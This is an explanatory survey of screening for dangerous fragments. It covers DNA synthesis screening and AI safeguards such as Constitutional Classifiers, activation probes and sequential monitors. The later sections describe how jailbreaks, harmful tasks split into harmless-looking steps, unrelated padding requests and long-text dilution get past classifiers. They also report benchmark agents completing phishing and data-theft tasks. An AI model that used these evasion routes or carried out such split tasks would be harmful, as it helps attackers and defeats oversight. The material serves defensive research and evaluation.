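Each position in a sequence can hold one of four letters, so there are 4ᴸ possible windows of length *L*. Suppose that the database of hazards contains *N* positions at which a window could match, and that all letters are random and equally common. The expected number of chance matches for one window is then

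*N* / 4ᴸ.

With a billion positions, the results are:

| Window length | Chance matches per window | Chance matches in an order of 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 950 | about 945,000 |
| 15 | about 1 | about 920 |
| 20 | about 0.0009 | about 0.9 |
| 30 | about 0.0000000009 | about 0.0000008 |

At 20 letters, a harmless order of 1,000 letters would still produce about one false match on average. At 30, fewer than one such order in a million would produce any. Real DNA contains repeats, and some letters are more common than others, so the true rates are higher, but at 30 letters the rate could rise a great deal and still be low.

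The calculation assumes that the program accepts only exact matches. A program that also accepts near matches catches altered copies of a hazard but raises more false alarms. About 37 million sequences differ from a given 30-letter window in five letters or fewer. If a program accepted all of them, the same 1,000-letter order would produce about 31 chance matches instead of almost none.

### Sequences that harmless organisms share

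Few of the false alarms at 30 letters or more are due to chance. Most occur because related organisms inherit many of the same genes, so a dangerous bacterium may share long stretches of DNA with a harmless one.

Shortening the window makes harmless DNA more likely to match dangerous DNA. Suppose a gene in a dangerous organism differs from its counterpart in a harmless relative only at every fortieth letter. Every 50-letter window includes at least one difference, so the harmless gene never matches exactly. But a 30-letter window can fit between two differences, and a quarter of the harmless gene's 30-letter windows match exactly.

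Laboratories add to the overlap by borrowing DNA from viruses. Many ordinary experiments switch genes on with a stretch of DNA from cytomegalovirus, which infects people. A program that flagged everything from human viruses would flag every order containing that stretch.

The 2024 framework made exceptions for shared sequences. A match to a regulated agent did not count if an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. Companies could also exempt genes that have no plausible part in disease, such as those for the basic machinery of a bacterial cell, but this exemption never applied to sequences from regulated viruses.

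### Subtracting the harmless pieces

SecureDNA, a free screening system, builds the exceptions into the definition. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Esvelt helped develop SecureDNA, which screens sequences as short as 30 letters, and this is relevant when weighing his criticism of the 50-letter minimum.

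The developers start with export-controlled pathogens and toxins, add all known viruses that can make people ill or spread between them, and cut the sequences into windows of 30 or 42 letters. Call this set of windows *H*. For some of the hazards they also compute a set *V* of variants, altered versions that would probably still work. They then search public databases for sequences from harmless sources, whose windows form a set *S*, and remove every window that occurs there. The forbidden set is what remains:

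*D* = (*H* ∪ *V*) \ *S*.

Here ∪ combines two sets and \ removes the members of the second from the first. An order matches if any of its windows is in *D*. The program also translates each order into protein and checks runs of 20 amino acids, the units of a protein, in much the same way. It has listed the variants beforehand, so it can look only for exact matches and avoid the false alarms that come with accepting every near match.

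The bakery's secret recipe illustrates this, with words in place of letters and windows of three words. Suppose one step is "brown the butter then add smoked tea", which contains five windows. Three of them, "brown the butter", "the butter then" and "butter then add", come off the list because ordinary cookbooks contain "brown the butter then add sugar". The other two, "then add smoked" and "add smoked tea", stay on it, along with computed variants such as "add smoky tea". A cook can still ask how to brown butter, but a request for the unusual part of the step gets flagged.

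This is a practical answer to the dilemma that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which forbidding every part of a forbidden whole forbids almost everything. SecureDNA stops dividing at 30 letters, so single letters and very short runs remain available to everyone. Above that length, it permits any part that a known harmless whole also contains. A sequence whose windows are all in *S* never causes an alarm, however many dangerous organisms share them.

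Excluding windows shared with harmless organisms does little to weaken screening when somebody orders a complete hazardous sequence. A viral genome of 30,000 letters has 29,971 windows of 30 letters, and one match is enough to flag the order. Even if harmless organisms shared nine-tenths of those windows, nearly 3,000 would remain. A short fragment has far fewer windows, so all of them may be shared, in which case the order passes.

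The contents of *S* must be chosen carefully, because a public database entry for a laboratory construct may contain a piece of a listed virus. Baum and colleagues judge entries by the organism's place in the family tree, by words such as "synthetic" in the description, and by the share of windows that match a hazard. They sometimes ignore matches within the same genus, presumably because matches with harmless close relatives would otherwise remove too much of the hazard from the list.

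### A test on real orders

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made, 67 million letters in all. About 96% of the sequences had no match. Another 2.6% matched only windows that the subtraction had removed, and 0.45% matched sequences in common laboratory use. The remaining 0.86% matched a hazard or a computed variant. Without the subtraction, about 3.9% of the sequences would have had a match instead of 1.3%.

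The system would have refused about 0.41% of the sequences until the customer proved they had permission. Baum and colleagues traced each refused sequence to a close relative of the hazard it matched and reported no random false alarms. Random matches were unlikely, because comparing 67 million letters with a billion positions should produce only about 0.06 chance matches at a window of 30 letters.

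Whether the false positive rate was zero depends on how a hazard is defined. Of the genes that matched a hazard, 18% came from viruses closely related to a regulated or potentially pandemic one, and the system refused them. Under a definition based on lists, those refusals would be false positives. Baum and colleagues count them as correct because nearly all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals, and laboratories that work with them should have a biosafety authority's permission anyway.

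Orders from ordinary customers are a poor test for false negatives, since they probably contain few real attempts to obtain a hazard. Some gaps follow from the definition itself. The system does not screen pieces shorter than 30 letters, and it misses hazards that nobody has listed and variants that nobody predicted. It would also pass a sequence that was dangerous only because of how it combined common parts.

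Variants are a growing concern because AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that it keeps its function but no longer closely resembles the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs, which their developers had updated for this threat, on fragments of such rewritten proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved with further upgrades. Screening at 50 letters therefore seems achievable even for altered sequences, though Horvitz still urges work on methods that do not rely on similarity.

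### Orders split between companies

A company can compare a customer's new order with that customer's earlier ones. EBRC gives this as one reason to keep records, and says records might in future help find sequences split between companies. At present, if three companies each receive a third of the pieces, each can correctly conclude that its third does not make up a sequence of concern. AI providers face the same problem when a user spreads requests over several services.

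NSTM-6 requires suppliers and screening programs to report orders that raise a flag, but a well-split order raises none. To catch one, someone would have to keep a shared record of orders that looked harmless. A screening service with many suppliers as clients might be well placed to do this, since it already receives their orders.

Such a record could still be useful even if nobody spotted the pattern in time. IFP argues that records make misused DNA easier to trace, and that fear of an investigation deters people a filter would miss. It compares this deterrent to hidden radio trackers in cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had a tracker in the US cities that introduced them, but theft fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars had one.

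A shared record would also include many legitimate orders. Over several years, a laboratory that develops tests for a dangerous virus may order dozens of short pieces that match the virus. Counting matches would flag that laboratory, so the program would have to check whether the pieces fit together into something harmful. Even then, as the record grew, legitimate orders would more often happen to include a complete set of such pieces.

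Customers object to a shared record of orders because an order can reveal which drug or crop a firm is developing, and the record would put years of such clues in one place. Some laboratories buy benchtop machines partly to keep that information secret. The list of hazards is also sensitive, because anyone who obtained it would learn which sequences experts consider dangerous and which ones the program doesn't check. When EBRC asked the industry about a common database, participants disagreed about how open it should be and could not settle who would decide its contents or pay for it.

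SecureDNA uses cryptography to protect both sides. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because the windows are so short that an attacker could hash likely sequences and compare the results. The supplier's computer therefore disguises each window with a random number and sends it to a group of key servers, which apply a secret key without being able to read the sequence. The supplier removes the disguise and sends the resulting code to the database, which compares it with hazard codes made with the same key and reports any match. No single server has the whole key. In the version Baum and colleagues illustrate, an attacker would have to break into three of five servers at about the same time to obtain it.

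With this method, the database receives almost no information about an order that matches no hazard, which largely answers the privacy objection for a single order. Split orders are harder because each piece may match nothing, and a monitor could connect the pieces only by storing some information about them and their buyers. Encryption might limit how much information the monitor gets, but the monitor would still have to keep a record of partial matches, most of which would come from honest laboratories.

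## Constitutional Classifiers: judging an answer together with its question

A DNA company can compare an order with a database letter by letter, but a chatbot company can't check for dangerous instructions this way because people can word them in too many ways to list. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, instead describes the restricted category in ordinary language and trains classifiers to apply the description. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

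### A category in words

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls the description a constitution. The constitution lists classes of harmful content, such as recipes for mustard gas, and classes of harmless content, such as recipes for mustard.

Sharma and colleagues published a sample constitution for chemical weapons. Its main harmful class combines a list of substances from the international treaty that bans such weapons with a list of stages, from acquiring ingredients to delivering the finished weapon. A conversation about a listed substance is harmful if it covers even one stage. The definition therefore covers some fragments, and its writers decide in advance which fragments contribute to the harm. One of the harmless classes sets a lower limit by permitting very basic or vague information about chemical weapons.

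The constitution becomes a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that belong to each class, and then writes answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Further programs multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.
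4. Anthropic trains a language model on the labeled examples until it can classify new text.

The classifier learns its boundary from the examples, so the boundary may differ from the one the constitution's writers intended. But they can read the definition, argue about it and change it, and then generate new examples. The distinctions can be quite fine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's safeguards now let users search source code for security flaws, but still block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often a step in an attack.

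The definition must also cover text that nobody can interpret. The bird-or-bicycle contest discarded unclear pictures, but a chatbot must either answer or refuse. Anthropic instructs its input classifier to flag any completely unintelligible conversation and any attempt to teach Claude a code, whatever the code is for. This safety margin will sometimes block people who invent ciphers for fun.

### What the harmless classes do

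The harmless part of the sample constitution is much longer than the harmful part. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as soap and batteries, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It also includes obviously harmful activities like counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content and other safeguards handle other crimes.

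Some of the harmless classes reuse the vocabulary of the harmful ones. The harmful classes mention purification, scaling up production and concentrating chemicals, while the harmless classes mention purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and "increasing concentration when working". These entries presumably keep the classifier from treating the words alone as a sign of danger.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the harmless classes matter by training classifiers without them, though still with a fixed collection of ordinary harmless text. Including the harmless classes improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%. Training on harmless examples helps a filter catch attacks because it lets the operator lower the threshold while keeping false positives rare. If innocent chemistry questions score as high as 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.7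 gets through. If training brings the innocent questions down to 0.4, the operator can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the attack.

Removing any one of the three groups (ordinary chemistry, other crimes or unrelated subjects) made the classifiers worse. In early experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by finding subjects that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

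Examples very close to the boundary were less useful. An automated system for inventing attacks also produced "benign" examples, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of the improved version because many were so similar to the harmful classes that they made the training data noisier. A written definition can't place the boundary more precisely than someone can label the examples near it.

### The 2025 version

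The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read Claude's output without the input.

The output classifier ran while Claude was still writing, so it always judged only the beginning of an answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In a test with 10,000 answers to simulated attacks, the system stopped 117 answers only after they had revealed something harmful.

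Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

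An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computing. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack it for a week. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

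The false positives mostly affected specialists. The improved version blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder set written for people with graduate training. This difference barely shows in an average over all traffic. If one request in a thousand is advanced chemistry, blocking 26% of those requests adds only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

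Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to illustrate how much the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets in practice. A dangerous project takes *N* steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. With full answers from an unguarded model, each step succeeds with probability 0.95. With the classifiers in place, they assumed, from the results of their best tester, that the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one, which gives a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance per step is then

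0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a project of 50 steps, the attacker's chance of success falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000, but for five steps it falls by a factor of only about three. The model assumes that the attacker cannot retry a failed step or get help with it elsewhere, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that lets some pieces through can still prevent a long project, but it protects much less against an attacker who lacks only a few pieces.

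### Reading the answer in the light of the question

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate checks on input and output could each miss harmful content whose parts were spread through a longer text. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the loss varied so much between attacks that the researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduced capability less.

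An exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request, replaced the two classifiers. It first reads the user's request alone. Then, as Claude writes, it reads the answer alongside the request, a few tokens at a time, and can stop the answer at any point.

The meaning of a fragment can depend on its context, and in a chat some of that context is in the question, so it helps to judge the question and answer together. The sentence "add the tea at the very end" is harmless in most conversations, and a classifier that sees only the answer should allow it. But if the user has asked for the last step of the bakery's secret cake, the same sentence reveals part of the recipe.

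The exchange classifier needed no special training. It was Cunningham and colleagues' existing input classifier, given the answers as well as the questions. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system needed 50% more computing than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced.

### A cheap first look

To reduce computation, the researchers used a lightweight first stage to examine all exchanges and send suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only trigger a second check, and the user notices nothing if that check clears the exchange. In an intermediate design, the first stage was a small language model that passed on about 10% of traffic.

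The final design uses a linear probe instead. As Claude processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations. The probe turns them into a score with a single formula:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means the estimated probability of harm is more than one half. Claude computes the activations anyway, so evaluating the formula is almost the only extra work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a typical open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

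The probe has to score unfinished answers, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the paragraph is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the probe would learn to give it a probability of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's share of the training error:

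*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens in the exchange).

If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, a token in the later passage counts exp(7), or about 1,100, times as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the shared opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any passage that scores high, which discourages false alarms.

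The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one stray word could not trigger the filter. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe with both changes let through about 1.4% of the harmful answers. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### Combining the scores

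When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, also built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier produces its own score, and the system combines the two:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

For example, a lecture on industrial chemistry might score 2 on the probe, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and −3 on the classifier, which corresponds to 5%. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. A system that blocked everything above 50% would allow the lecture, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

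Combining two scores works best when their errors differ. On the collected attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than a second, separate classifier's scores did, and pairing the classifier with the probe caught more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for the comparison, which inflates the results slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well.

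The classifier can overrule the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe gives a low score, because those are never passed to it.

### What each change contributed

Cunningham and colleagues again paid outsiders to attack each system, this time with eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

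| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifier with a small model as first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

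The exchange classifier improved robustness the most, cutting the rate of high-risk attacks from about 19 to 9 per million attempts. The intermediate two-stage design kept that rate and reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software account for about a factor of three of that reduction. Adding the probe cut compute by a further factor of eight and lowered the rate to 5 per million, but slightly increased refusals.

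These rates are based on very few successful attacks. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old system, testers would find about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three new designs combined. Testers found eight high-risk attacks against them, while the old rate would predict about 19. But these comparisons are uncertain because one person may make thousands of related attempts, and because the rewards, some of the questions and the protected models changed between tests.

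No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Paid testers of the intermediate design also found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and considerable effort. A clean result in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that a system would withstand a more determined attacker.

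The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The system ran as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them, and the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing and an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third, so most of the improvement since 2025 must have come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or different thresholds.

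### What a single exchange leaves out

Within one exchange, the classifier receives both the request and the answer. This largely removes the usual difficulty with a recovery rule, that nobody knows which fragments the other party already has. If a user scatters the parts of a request through a long text and Claude puts them together in its answer, the classifier's input includes the assembled result.

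Judging an answer together with its question doesn't solve the problem when a user spreads requests across conversations. The thief who asks for one step of the recipe per conversation still gets all of it. The classifier's input may include earlier turns of the same conversation, but monitors that look for a harmful task building up over many turns are a separate kind of safeguard. Reading the answer also doesn't show who is asking.

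A classifier that judges more text at once can also miss harmful content more easily. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Suppose a probe scores each harmless token −1 and each of 50 harmful tokens 5, then averages the scores. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same 50 harmful tokens bring the average to only −0.97, close to the −1 of a harmless text.

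Google's researchers therefore tried probes that use the highest score anywhere in the text, or the highest average over any ten tokens in a row. These did better on long inputs, but a longer text also has more places where a harmless passage can score high by accident. The researchers trained the probes only on short texts because training on long ones cost over ten times as much.

### Similar safeguards at Google and OpenAI

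Google's probes read only the user's input, so they cannot use the answer to clarify an ambiguous question. They also make more decisions alone than Anthropic's probe. The probe lets low-scoring requests through, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends only those in between to a language model for review. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini on every request. Google has since deployed probes of this kind, but the researchers acknowledge that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

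In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, which a slower reasoning model then compares with a written list of threats. Detecting a subject is easier than detecting harm, and an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to avoid the second stage. But honest biologists constantly trigger the first stage, so the system relies almost entirely on the second to separate harmful conversations from legitimate ones.

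OpenAI tested this two-stage system on deliberately difficult cases:

| Field | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful answers caught | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, checking both helped noticeably in biology but added less than one percentage point in cybersecurity over checking answers alone. The small gain in cybersecurity suggests that the two checks missed mostly the same cases. A second check helps little if both the prompt and the answer resemble ordinary programming.

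The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Its testers could read the safety model's reasoning and see how it labeled each attempt, which real attackers cannot do. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI has since built on these safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

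Anthropic's classifiers have not stopped every attack in outside tests either. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack set off many alarms before it succeeded, and the institute concluded that an effective defence also has to monitor interactions in batches. OpenAI already does something similar by reviewing accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. But a review that starts from alarms misses an attacker who asks for one step of a recipe at a time, because those requests never set one off.

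## Harmless-looking steps in one conversation

A thief who wants the bakery's recipe may ask for all five steps, one after another, in a single conversation. This is the easiest kind of split task for a stateful monitor, because the requests are already grouped together. But the monitor still has to decide when to intervene, since stopping the first request would block honest cooks, and waiting until the last would let the thief get most of the recipe.

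### Tasks that models refuse whole and complete in pieces

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, introduced DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks. They include questions, requests for pictures, and jobs for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a terminal. Every task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. Pramod and colleagues, who later built on the agent tasks, report that people checked how those tasks had been split. In the paper's tests of the split tasks on leading models of the time, attacks on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 87% of the time on average.

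More recent agents have the same weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful agent tasks in areas such as financial crime and evidence tampering. The paper tested seven agents on these tasks, both whole and split into an average of six steps.

| Agents | Refused whole tasks | Refused any step of split tasks | Completed whole tasks | Completed split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
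| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.3 | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Agents that failed to finish a split task usually did so because they made mistakes with the tools. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking rather than caution. They also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its safety training removed. It completed none of them, even though it never refused, so an attacker would have needed a stronger model.

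DecompBench clears the conversation after every step to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each. An agent can notice earlier steps only from the changes those steps left in its files and databases. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents do without memory of earlier requests, and does not show how often they would refuse if they remembered those requests.

### A monitor that keeps every request

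DecomposedHarm proposes a sequential monitor as a defence. This second language model reads all the user's requests so far whenever a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful aim and stops the conversation when that probability passes a threshold. When the thief asks for the third step of the recipe, the monitor evaluates the first three steps together.

The best version had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Cost matters here because the monitor reads the early requests again and again. If *n* requests are equally long, the monitor has to read

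1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

request-lengths of text, which for seven requests is 28 instead of 7. A small model with a carefully written prompt makes this affordable.

The 93% depends on a generous way of counting successes. Pramod and colleagues explain that each harmful task in DecomposedHarm has a mark at the request where the harmful aim becomes achievable, and that any flag up to that request counts as a success. A monitor that stopped every conversation at the first request would therefore have a perfect defence rate. It would do badly on harmless conversations, which the evaluation also covers, but the evaluation does not penalize a monitor for stopping a harmful conversation before there is good reason to.

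*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test of whether a monitor can find harm that no single step contains. The study used sequences of two to five prompts for image generators. Each picture looks ordinary, but in order the pictures convey a hateful message about a group of people. Five image generators from Google and OpenAI refused or failed to produce only 2.2% to 6.2% of the stories. People judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful.

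Leng and colleagues then had a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read all the prompts so far before each new picture. It stopped 107 of 110 hateful stories and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. The harmless stories had nearly the same characters and settings as the hateful ones, so the model could not have told the two apart by subject alone. When the same model saw only the finished pictures, it caught 67.5% of the hateful sets.

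A detector's false positive rate on near-copies of attacks can differ greatly from its rate on everyday traffic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested three multi-turn detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats, after setting each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark. Two detectors raised no false alarms. The third flagged 11.6% of the chats, or 20.0% when the researchers set its threshold on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. An operator therefore cannot take a threshold from a benchmark and expect the same error rate with real users.

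### Unrelated requests in between

An attacker can also hide the steps among unrelated requests. Pramod and colleagues tested this by inserting harmless requests into harmful conversations, with a probability of one half for each gap between steps. The average conversation grew from about 30 messages to 42. With Google's open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, the share of harmful conversations caught fell by only one to five percentage points. This agrees with the DecomposedHarm paper, which found that mixing in random tasks made harm harder to recognise but that its sequential monitors remained robust.

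Unrelated requests dilute the evidence without removing any of it, so a monitor that keeps the whole conversation still has every harmful step. A monitor with a short memory is easier to defeat. Suppose the thief asks a gardening question between each of the five recipe steps and the next, making nine requests in all. A monitor that keeps only the last five requests never has more than three of the steps at once.

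### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published their benchmark in October 2026 to measure when a monitor raises its first flag as well as whether it raises one. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of conversations with AI agents:

| Kind of transcript | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 582 | 583 |
| Split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in | 582 | (same 583) |
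| Harmful split tasks that the agent refuses partway | | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections | 1,881 | 947 |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it. The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm and have three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. Gemma 4 26B wrote the agent's side of those conversations, including simulated tool results, so no real system was involved.

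The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are language models with different prompts, two use the guard model Llama Guard 4 with different lists of forbidden content, and one uses the guard model Qwen3Guard. The configurations differ in how much of the conversation they read, after which messages they give a score, and whether they rate the aim of the requests or the agent's behaviour. Three of the 17 rate suspicion directly from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the scores of the rest to that scale. A score at or above the threshold counts as a flag.

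### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues measure timing against a harm window, which they define by the agent's actions. They mark three messages in each harmful transcript:

- *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- *O* is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall aim.
- *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the message with the tool call that carries out that aim.

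The window is *W* = [*E*, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀]. If *t*\* is the message at which the monitor raises its first flag, with *t*\* = ∞ if it never does, a good monitor should

maximise P(*t*\* ∈ *W* | the transcript is harmful)

subject to P(*t*\* < ∞ | the transcript is harmless) ≤ α.

The monitor should raise its first flag inside the window as often as possible while flagging at most a share α of harmless transcripts. The researchers set α at 10%.

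Their running example is a conversation of 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71, in which a user leads an agent through a phishing scheme that ends in the theft of a company's financial data. At message 1, the agent has only announced a web search for public information about the company. Flagging the conversation at that point is too early, since many honest users make such requests. At message 14, the agent drafts a deceptive email, but the benchmark still counts a flag as early because an unsent draft has harmed nobody.

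The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. It closes at message 68, when the agent passes on the stolen data, having committed to doing so at message 67. A flag at message 25 or 67 therefore earns full credit, although the agent has already obtained and used employees' passwords by message 67. A flag at message 71, when the agent reports that it has finished, is too late to stop anything.

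This window is unusually long, at 44 messages. The median is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for prompt injections.

### Good detection, poor timing

The usual overall measure of a monitor is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. On split tasks, most of the prompted monitors did well, and the main one that judges the agent's actions in context reached 0.95 with Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model.

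The same monitors did poorly on timing. The next table shows where their first flags fell. Each threshold was set in advance to flag about 10% of a separate group of harmless transcripts. For the last monitor in the table, one call to the model picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation, and a second call scores them without seeing the rest.

| What the monitor reads and rates (Gemma 4 26B) | AUC | Too early | In the window | Too late | Never |
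|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 0.90 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation; the aim of the requests | 0.96 | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.95 | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Pramod and colleagues' headline figures are higher because they use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test transcripts within the 10% limit. With thresholds chosen this way, monitors that judge actions placed their first flag in the window for 33% to 50% of harmful split tasks, and the monitor that rates the aim of the requests did so for 17%.

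A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag at the wrong time, because the AUC uses only the highest score in each transcript and ignores where it occurs. Suppose a monitor gives message 14 of the phishing conversation a 9 and gives no message in a harmless conversation more than a 4. It separates the two perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 5, its first flag comes eleven messages before the window opens and gets no credit for timing.

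Very few flags came late, so the dispute is almost entirely about early ones. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target, which they deliberately defined as coming before the window. Two were for steps that already met the definition of harm, so the label was probably late. One had no basis in the conversation. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed first flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they tried.

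Part of the second monitor's poor result is also an artefact. It scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When Pramod and colleagues recalculated the result with flags allowed only on the agent's messages, the monitor's best score rose from 17% to 41%.

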